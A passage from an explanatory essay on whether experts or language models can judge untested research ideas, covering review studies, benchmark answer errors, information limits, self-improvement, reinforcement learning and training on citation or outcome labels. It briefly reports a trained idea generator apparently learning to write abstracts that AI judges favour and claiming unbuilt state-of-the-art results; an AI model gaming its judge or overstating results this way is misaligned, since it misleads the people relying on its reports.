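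Cortes and Lawrence compared the papers' review scores with their citation counts seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. That conclusion may be a little harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality.

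Low agreement can also make experts look worse than they are. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better and that two experts each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If experts make mistakes independently, 53% agreement corresponds to experts who are right 62% of the time, and 77% agreement to experts who are right 87% of the time. But researchers who trained in the same programmes and read the same blogs may well make the same mistakes, in which case they could agree 77% of the time and still be right no more often than chance. Somebody has to carry out the ideas to find out how often the experts are right.

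### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In one of two linked Stanford experiments on language model research, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*) paid 49 researchers to write one idea each and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them without knowing their source. The AI ideas scored 5.64 out of ten for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was significant in three statistical tests.

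Individual reviewers were unreliable, agreeing only 56% of the time on which ideas belonged at the top and which at the bottom. As a group, though, they clearly found the AI ideas more novel than the human ones. The human ideas were not their writers' best work. Most writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas.

For the second experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. They assigned the ideas at random within each person's preferred topics and did not allow changes to the core method. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing who had come up with the ideas.

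| Average score out of ten | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind, though with 43 projects the final difference could easily be chance. The larger fall in their scores is much harder to explain by chance.

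The main reason seems to be that the first reviewers had to imagine the results and assumed they would be good. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method barely beat a simpler one, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that almost nobody had mentioned earlier. In the first study, the overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

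Some AI ideas also called for work that was too expensive. One included a study in which native speakers of several languages would rate the model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a potentially major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea had a model do the rating instead, and a later reviewer complained about that. This happened with six AI ideas and no human ones, but excluding those six did not change the main result.

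A thousand more reviewers at the first stage would have measured the preference for AI ideas more precisely, but that preference would have predicted the projects' outcomes just as poorly, because the reviewers shared the same error.

Scores from before and after the work were also almost unrelated. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ones. With so few projects and such noisy reviews, Si and colleagues would have found a weak correlation even if the first reviewers had some insight. All the ideas were about prompting a model, so the result may not apply to other research. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model. Still, the weak correlation fits with another experiment, described in a later section, in which experts predicting research results were right 48.9% of the time.

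### When the answer key is wrong

Experts also make mistakes about questions with known answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models with extremely difficult questions contributed by hundreds of specialists. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, had experts check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. In 29% of them, the official answer conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

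The exam's developers then did their own check and revised their paper. They put the error rate at 18%, or 25% if one expert's objection is enough to count an answer as wrong. Much of the difference between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts must object. Either way, roughly a fifth or more of the answers in these subjects were doubtful.

FutureHouse blames the incentives behind the exam, which rewarded questions that models could not answer. This tends to select questions whose official answers are wrong. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and a model can correctly answer 90% of the rest. The model will fail 95 of the 950 sound questions and appear to fail nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because its answers won't match the key. A developer who keeps only the failures is left with about 145 questions, about a third of them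 faulty. Expert-data companies run the same risk when they pay for questions that models can't answer, and the risk grows as models improve.

Errors like these can at least be corrected. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the exam, sorts them into faults in the question, the answer and the written solution. For example, some questions leave out a condition that a solver needs, and later theory has invalidated others. A second expert with enough time can find such faults by checking the literature.

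### Which judgments are good enough to train on?

Random error in expert judgments mostly makes training data more expensive, because a reward model needs many comparisons to average out personal quirks. Errors that experts share are more dangerous, because training pushes the language model towards whatever the experts wrongly reward. A model trained on the first round of Stanford reviews might have learned to propose exciting studies that were too expensive to run.

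Answers to settled questions are good enough if a second expert has checked them against the literature. Judgments of finished work also look usable, especially for recognising bad work. Si and colleagues report 66% reviewer agreement for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 72% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024, compared with 56% for untested ideas on the same measure. Reviewers agree more when they can see results, although this does not prove that they are right.

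For untested ideas, the only preferences worth keeping are those where a confident expert sees a large difference between the ideas, preferably after a discussion. A developer should still carry out some of the ideas to check for errors the experts share. Experts' rankings of several promising ideas are not good enough, because the NeurIPS committees and the Stanford reviewers did worst when comparing such ideas.

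Being selective takes a lot of expert time. Based on the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe, researchers spent about 90 hours scoring and discussing the proposals, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs they kept. At that rate, 50 qualified people working full-time would need about seven years to produce 720,000 comparisons, rather than a little over one year at nine minutes each. A larger project could get more pairs per hour by comparing more of the proposals with one another, but the shortage of qualified people would still be much worse than if each comparison took nine minutes.

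### Are the best few experts much better?

One reply is that all these studies measured ordinary experts. TASTE's researchers had at most four years of experience in AI safety, and most of the reviewers in the first Stanford study were doctoral students or postdocs. Perhaps only a few dozen people, with far better records, have the judgment that AI companies want. If so, a low average would be a reason to choose experts more carefully, and good judgment would be even scarcer than the market suggests.

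This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Baig and colleagues report that before discussion, each of their ten researchers agreed with the others between 45% and 61% of the time, based on 12 to 53 comparisons per person. With samples this small, ten equally good judges would show about as much spread by luck. After discussion, one researcher's strongly confident preferences matched other people's every time, but in only seven comparisons. Someone with the average rate of 68% would manage that about 7% of the time, so it is not very surprising that one person did when seven had the chance.

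Agreement with colleagues is also a poor way to find an exceptional judge, because someone with better judgment than their colleagues will often disagree with them, as will someone with bad taste. We can tell which is which only by comparing their judgments with later results.

A better test would be to ask many researchers to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them, and then score the predictions. A developer would need roughly 100 predictions from each researcher to distinguish one who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. A researcher who gets only a few clear results a year from their own projects would take decades to reach 100, but they could also predict the results of other people's experiments. A large AI company runs enough experiments to collect 100 predictions per person much sooner.

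## Can a model trained on existing knowledge judge beyond it?

If experts cannot supply enough reliable judgments on open questions, a developer might hope to get them from a model trained on almost everything those experts have published. The strongest argument that this must fail rests on a single inequality from information theory.

### The data processing inequality

Let W be an unknown fact about the world, such as which of two mixtures of the nine languages produces the better model. Let T be the text that a model trained on, and let J be the judgment that the model computes from it. The mutual information I(W; T) is the number of bits by which reading T would reduce a perfect reasoner's uncertainty about W. The data processing inequality is

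$$I(W;J) \le I(W;T)$$

In words, a judgment computed from the text holds no more information about the fact than the text does. The proof splits the information that T and J jointly hold about W in two ways:

$$I(W;T) + I(W;J \mid T) = I(W;J) + I(W;T \mid J)$$

The bar means "given", so I(W; J | T) is what the judgment adds about W for someone who already has the text. This term is zero because the model computed J from T. I(W; T | J) cannot be negative, so I(W; J) cannot be larger than I(W; T). The proof holds for a model of any size, however long it reasons.

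Suppose that the two mixtures are equally likely to be better before anyone looks at the literature, and that the literature justifies only 60% confidence in one of them. The literature then provides about 0.03 bits of the one bit needed to settle the question. A model working from the literature alone can be right on at most 60% of such questions on average. Being right on 80% would take at least 0.28 bits. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that a built-in preference for simple explanations does not remove this limit.

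This looks especially damaging for research taste, since so much of what experts learn from failed experiments never reaches print.

### What the limit allows

The limit on a model's judgment depends on everything in its training text, and no expert has read more than a small fraction of that text. Someone who has trained multilingual models may never have seen a relevant paper on speech recognition. A model that draws on both fields could outperform every living specialist and still be well within that limit.

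Mutual information also ignores how much computation it takes to use the information. The product of two large prime numbers contains all the information needed to recover them, but recovering them may take more computation than anyone has. Likewise, mathematical axioms already settle every theorem that follows from them, so a proof adds no information in this sense, even if it took people a century to find. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* acknowledges that when computation is finite, different ways of representing and searching the same information make different parts of it usable. The inequality therefore places almost no limit on mathematics. The language experiment is a mixed case, because published measurements of how models learn from repeated text may imply part of the answer, but some of it probably depends on facts that nobody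 has measured.

New observations raise the limit itself. If O is the result of an experiment, a model that has both the text and the result can use

$$I(W;T,O) = I(W;T) + I(W;O \mid T)$$

Training a small model on each mixture and comparing their errors would supply most of the missing 0.97 bits.

A human expert who relies on the same literature as the model is under the same limit, and has read less. Experts also have their own unpublished observations, but a large AI company has unpublished observations of its own.

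### Models that outperform their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can play chess better than every person it learned from. From about a billion games on the website Lichess, they kept only those by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a separate small language model for each ceiling. The models saw the moves and results but never the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. The models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500.

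A language model gives each possible move a probability. If it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities, it imitates the mixture of players in its data, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it then cannot outperform the best of them. If it nearly always picks the most probable move, it in effect takes a vote among those players. Because weak players blunder in different ways, the vote usually removes their blunders. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents serious mistakes.

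The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data lacked diversity, and they found that players in that set chose less varied moves in common positions.

A small calculation shows why diversity matters. Suppose five judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three are right is

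$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.683$$

If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 such judges, it is right 85% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge. If they share an opinion that is right 60% of the time on half of the questions and judge the rest independently, the majority of five is right 64% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 80%. If a shared misconception makes each judge right only 40% of the time but their other mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, which is worse than one judge.

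The reviewers in the first Stanford study shared roughly this kind of misconception when they assumed the experiments would succeed. A model that averaged their opinions would have reproduced it. Zhang and colleagues say their own result is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Selecting and combining sources

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass its sources: averaging across them, selecting the better source for each question, and combining what different sources know. The researchers tested all three using facts about fictional people and places. They trained a language model on paragraphs about these facts written by simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs.

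In a test of averaging, each expert was set up to be right about only 20% of the facts. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was still the most common even without a majority.

Selection can work even when most people share the same false belief, provided that those who know better do more of the writing. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

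$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here r_a(x) is how well expert a does on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a. The average runs over the test questions. Experts must therefore tend to write about the questions they answer better than other experts do. When this tendency was strong and there were enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

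The scientific literature meets this condition for much ordinary knowledge, since organic chemists write most of what people read about organic chemistry. It probably meets it less well for ideas that don't work. Someone who tried an idea and found it didn't work often publishes nothing, while people who have only heard of the idea may keep recommending it.

Combining knowledge was the hardest task. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts, each known to a different expert, so no expert could answer alone. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Rewording the single facts in more ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60%, because each step was then a fact that some expert knew.

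This route matters most for research taste. Hamming defines a problem as important when somebody has a reasonable attack on it, and that attack may come from a field the problem's specialists don't follow. A model trained on both fields could match the attack to the problem. But Abreu and colleagues used far simpler questions, and they say their framework does not cover discovering a skill that none of the sources has.

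### Can a model improve by checking itself?

A model could try to go beyond existing knowledge by writing many answers, keeping those it judges correct and training on them. This works only if it is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Researchers call the difference between these abilities the generation–verification gap. Sudoku has a large gap because filling in the grid can take an hour, while checking it takes a minute.

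Suppose a fraction q of a model's answers are correct, and that its check accepts a fraction a of the correct answers and b of the wrong ones. The fraction of accepted answers that are correct is

$$q' = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct (q), and the check accepts 80% of correct answers (a) and 20% of wrong ones (b). Then 63% of the accepted answers are correct, and training on them should help. If the check accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, the figure stays at 30% however many answers the model writes. If it accepts the model's mistakes more often than its correct answers, with a at 60% and b at 80%, the figure falls to 24%. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model that selects its own outputs can amplify its false beliefs in this way, by choosing answers that agree with them.

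The gains also tend to run out. If the check always gives the same result for the same answer, a second round of training adds little, because nearly everything the retrained model writes already passes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current self-improvement consistently levels off and that models' checks on themselves are fragile. Training on unfiltered output is worse, because over several generations the model loses the diversity that a useful vote needs.

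*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* emphasizes whether a system keeps "channels through which its own current model can be proved wrong". A human expert can provide such a channel, as can a proof checker or a laboratory.

For untested research ideas, the gap in difficulty between judging and generating may be very small. A model can write a plausible proposal in a minute, but it is hard to tell whether the proposal is any good. Even the best model on TASTE was only slightly better than chance at picking the proposals that researchers preferred. The gap is much wider once somebody has run the experiment, because seeing that a new method did worse than a simpler one is far easier than inventing a method that does better.

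### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Verifiable rewards check a model's answers without relying on the model's own judgment, so they should offer good conditions for learning something new. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether models trained this way gain new abilities or only become more reliable at what they could already do.

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is

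$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a question in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. Suppose the model has a 1% chance on each of two questions, and training raises its chance on the first to 50% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. Its average success rate in one attempt rises from 1% to 25%, which makes it much more useful, but its average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second question.

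*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had solved 25 hard problems, and at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning for 24 of them.

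Training a small model on worked solutions from a stronger model did expand the range of problems the small model could solve. The data processing inequality would lead us to expect this, because the solutions brought in outside information. The result may also explain why developers pay experts to write out their reasoning step by step.

Against this view, the developers of ProRL, a method for much longer reinforcement learning, argued that base models keep up with trained ones only in areas where they were already well trained, and that long training can extend a model's reasoning elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing a ProRL model with its base model on 3,404 questions, allowing at least 1,024 attempts at each. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Of the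 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly supports the developers' argument.

On one type of puzzle, colouring the points of a network, training raised the success rate in one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other types, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts. So reinforcement learning added some abilities, though the losses outnumbered the gains in every model Wu and colleagues tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues again that reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities, this time when the training follows a curriculum.

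These results don't show that the limit is permanent. The models were small by 2026 standards, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. They also point out that reinforcement learning has discovered new strategies in games such as Go. Language models may fall short because they explore too little. Training can reward a good answer only after the model has produced it, which is also why developers prefer tasks that a model already solves some of the time.

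For research taste, training might be useful if it only makes a model more reliable, without adding any new ability. A base model that picks the right experiment once in 2,048 attempts doesn't help a researcher who can't recognise the right one, but a model trained to pick well nearly every time would. However, if training removes rare ideas along with bad ones, the model may become a more dependable judge of conventional research but less likely to propose anything surprising.

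### The 1911 test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a test of whether a model can go far beyond what it has read. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

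The data processing inequality does not rule out a model judging beyond existing knowledge. Einstein worked from other people's measurements and from thought experiments, such as imagining what someone would feel in a falling lift. His success suggests that existing knowledge and ordinary experience held enough information for someone who could use it to develop new theories.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models cannot propose new explanations the way Einstein did with general relativity. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates deduction (working out what follows from premises), induction (finding a rule that fits many examples) and abduction (proposing a new explanation). He accepts that a modern model could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions, but he argues that there was too little data to reach those assumptions by induction.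 Models therefore need abduction, which he thinks their structure prevents, and he suggests giving them simulations of the physical world to reason with. His account of Einstein's discovery is persuasive as history, but it doesn't show that a language model could never learn to propose explanations.

Early attempts have mostly failed. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on material from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and a version of Einstein's lift thought experiment. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to light quanta. Usually it produced plausible period language without grasping how the phenomena were related. Hla had also chosen the observations and the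 thought experiment, so even a success would have left much of research taste untested.

The largest such model in April 2026 was talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Although it had never seen a computer program, it could write a few very simple ones after reading some examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example.

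Keeping later knowledge out of Talkie's training proved difficult. Its output included information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some documents had the wrong date or a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues also used a current Claude model to grade Talkie's answers during later training. Because the grader was itself trained on modern physics, its grades could contain hints for a model taking the 1911 test.

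Talkie's weaknesses are poor evidence about what today's best models could do with the same knowledge. Scanning errors make old text much less useful for training, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect enough text to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A cutoff of 1911 would leave even less text. If a GPT-3.5-level model failed to find general relativity, it might just be too weak.

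An experiment with simulated planets avoids the shortage of text. 张 reports that in July 2026 the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from many planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. One simple law fitted all the data, so how the model learned explains the failure better than missing information does.

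General relativity is also only one discovery, and a single pass or fail reveals little about a model's judgment. Levine and colleagues suggest looking at other inventions made after their model's cutoff, such as Sikorsky's helicopter and Turing's theoretical computing machine. One could also take pairs of research programmes under way in 1930, ask a model with a cutoff that year which programme in each pair would achieve more, and score its answers against what happened later. A few hundred pairs would be enough to distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing.

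## Can records of past research teach a model good judgment?

Comparing a model's choices with what happened later can train the model as well as test it. For many pairs of old research ideas, a developer can look up which one did better and use the answer as a training label without asking an expert. Some labels record how other researchers received a paper, through citations, review scores or the rank of the journal that accepted it. Outcome labels record how well an idea worked, for example in a results table where one method beats another.

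The two can point in opposite directions. A paper on multilingual training might collect thousands of citations because it came with a useful dataset, even though the method it proposed lost to a simpler one. (Developers can also extract rubrics from papers, but a model then has to apply them, which brings AI feedback back in.)

### Predicting which paper gets cited

Tong and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They took 2.1 million preprints from before 2025, paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and labelled the more cited paper as the better one. The two citation counts had to differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count, so a pair with 100 and 80 citations did not qualify. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

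The model reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A program can check each answer against the citation counts, which turns a matter of opinion into a verifiable reward. In one example, the model compared a new algorithm for reinforcement learning with a method for generating training instructions, both from July 2025. It correctly picked the algorithm, arguing that optimisation methods stay useful for longer.

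The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in which it picks the paper the label favours) from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6%. A one-point lead on 1,000 pairs is too small to show that the trained model is better, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science. GPT-5.4 may have learned much of the same judgment from its general training, or it may have memorized which papers became famous.

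The test pairs were also fairly easy, because the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser and at least 32 more. The test therefore provides little evidence about choosing between similarly promising papers, which is where human reviewers do worst.

A model gets credit only if it picks the right paper in both orders, since models often favour whichever option comes first. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores zero. The smallest model that Tong and colleagues tested rose from 5% to 62%, but much of that gain probably came from learning to ignore the order. The gain from 69.7% to 82.7% is better evidence of judgment because the model that made it was already fairly consistent.

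The same 30-billion-parameter model improved on several other tests:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025, after the original model's release | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
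| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The results for late 2025 are the most convincing, because the original model could not have read those papers. The transfer from computer science to other fields is real but weaker, and the gain in biology is nine pairs out of 160. The high score on peer review is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from pairs that reviewers rarely need help judging. Tong and colleagues used only papers from the top and bottom 10% of each year's ratings, and the typical pair was 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale.

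### Training a model to propose ideas

A judge that can rank ideas can also serve as a reward model for training another model to propose them. Tong and colleagues gave a second model a highly cited paper and asked it for several follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with every other one, as in a round-robin tournament, and each idea's reward was its win rate:

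$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

G is the number of ideas, and s(o_i, o_j) is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 if it loses. Eight ideas require 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons has a win rate of 0.71. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to generate ideas with high win rates, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

After this training, the proposer's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Three other language models picked the winners by majority vote, predicting which idea would get more citations if both became papers. These models had been right about 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but the abstracts of those papers described finished work. Nobody carried out any of the new ideas, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

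This limitation looks serious because the proposer still beat its original version 73% of the time when they used an untrained model as the tournament judge. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the citation data. The proposer may mainly have learned to write abstracts that language models rate highly.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to make the judge less sensitive to presentation. They criticise Tong and colleagues for comparing papers with different goals and for using abstracts, where a confident report of results may reveal which paper was more successful. They extracted a research goal and a description of the idea, without its results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, and divided the papers into five levels by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more.

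Their reward model, with 8 billion parameters, picked the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and 20% for guessing. It was within one level 90.6% of the time. But each goal came from one paper with one idea, so the model could do well by learning which goals are popular, which would not help it choose between two ways of reaching the same goal.

Kale and colleagues used this reward and a separate set of papers to train a model to propose research ideas. The share of its ideas that a majority of three AI judges rated impactful rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. The share rose for each judge, but after training, GPT-5.1 rated 20% of the ideas impactful while GPT-4.1 rated 82% impactful. One of the trained model's ideas, a method for detecting fake faces, included a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had built it.

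### Why AI judges are a weak test of these ideas

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared an AI judge's ratings of research ideas with what researchers later published. A model wrote 100 ideas after reading papers from before June 2023, and another 100 from only the name of a topic. Each idea scored points if it closely resembled a paper from the next 30 months, and more if that paper was well cited or appeared at a leading conference. The ideas based on reading averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119, but the AI judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of ten.

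Among the ideas based on reading, those the judge rated higher for novelty were less likely to resemble successful later work (a correlation of −0.29), as were those it rated higher for expected impact (−0.22). The model's training data ran to December 2023 and may have included some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, which weakens the evidence. Jiang also used only one judge, a fairly small model.

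Other tests found similar problems. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI judges rated several versions of the same idea, some with content removed or a logical flaw added. They gave the sounder version a higher score only 50% of the time, with ties counting as failures. A simple AI critic in *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) gave real, highly cited hypotheses an average of 4.78, below the 5.20 it gave to ideas written by models. It marked down the real hypotheses as unoriginal because they were in its training data. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds that a judge who sees only the text often can't tell an idea that researchers carried out from an untested rewrite.

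Better judges can reduce these errors. Ji and colleagues raised their figure from 50% to 76% by adding a trained module that warns the judge about writing style. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that the judge Tong and colleagues trained matched human annotators' opinions on impact 76.7% of the time, while two annotators matched each other 80.0% of the time. But those annotators hadn't carried out the ideas either. In the Stanford experiments, scores given before the ideas were carried out were almost unrelated to scores given afterwards, so agreement with people who have only read an idea is weak evidence that the idea will succeed.

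### Learning from journals

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on a journal's prestige and an author's connections, so they used the original publishing decision as the label instead. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and trained models to predict a paper's tier from a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. After training on a few thousand papers, the best model in each field scored between 55% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology).

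In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same pitches, and each pitch got about three ratings. Excluding ties, their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time. The best trained model scored 59.2%, and eleven leading models without that training averaged 31.1%.

The editors were at a disadvantage because the model had studied 4,479 examples of how these journals sort papers. It might also have learned which topics each journal tends to publish, without learning which ideas are good. Gong and colleagues argue that untrained models would do better if such shortcuts were available, but a model could learn a shortcut during training. The method is at least very cheap. Training for all eight fields took 72 GPU hours and about $80 in fees.

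### Predicting which method works

Outcome labels avoid some of these difficulties because they record what happened in an experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can predict which of two methods for the same research goal did better on a set of benchmarks. The methods might be two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, for example.

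Wen and colleagues extracted methods and results from conference papers. They paired only methods tested in the same paper, because two papers may use different data or settings. They counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one, and left the results out of the method descriptions. This gave 6,000 training pairs and 1,585 test pairs. At least one method in each test pair was newer than the model's knowledge cutoff.

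The labels were free only in that other researchers had already paid for the experiments. A language model extracted them and made mistakes, most often by misreading whether a high number was good or bad. A high attack success rate, for example, is good in a paper about attacks and bad in a paper about defences. Wen and colleagues therefore paid students to check the test set, but nobody checked the training pairs. Reviewers still found errors in 11% of the test labels in the first round of cross-checking, and in 2.5% by the fourth.

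Before making a prediction, the system searches for older papers on similar methods and summarises them. In a trial without any training on past results, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 42% to 53% when the system summarised whole papers, but lowered it to 39% when the system used only abstracts. The details that help predict a result, such as what happened when researchers removed one part of a method, are often in the body of a paper rather than its abstract.

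Training made a much larger difference, raising GPT-4.1 from about 52% to 77%. Wen and colleagues describe the 52% as no better than guessing, but a model must be right in both orders, which makes it hard to know what guessing would score. Models have some of this ability even without this training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites earlier work in which they beat chance at picking the better of two ideas, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that newer models predict experiment scores more accurately. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%, so past results seem to help most when a model already knows a good deal about the field. The difference between the two models would also be hard to explain if the pairs contained an easy shortcut.

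Wen and colleagues then recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, who spent an average of 9.1 minutes on each judgment. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each of 45 difficult pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, raised the human score to 60.0%.

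A difference of seven pairs could be luck, so this is weak evidence that the system is better than experts in general. The stronger finding is that the experts' votes helped little. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. The experts probably also shared some mistakes. On pairs where the more mathematically complex method did worse, they often chose it, while the system did not.

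Wen and colleagues also tested whether their system relied on superficial features. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods did not noticeably reduce its accuracy. They then used a language model to generate hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised methods. Across the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81% when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one. So the system relied somewhat on such features, but it was usually right even when they were misleading.

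### Do the lessons carry over?

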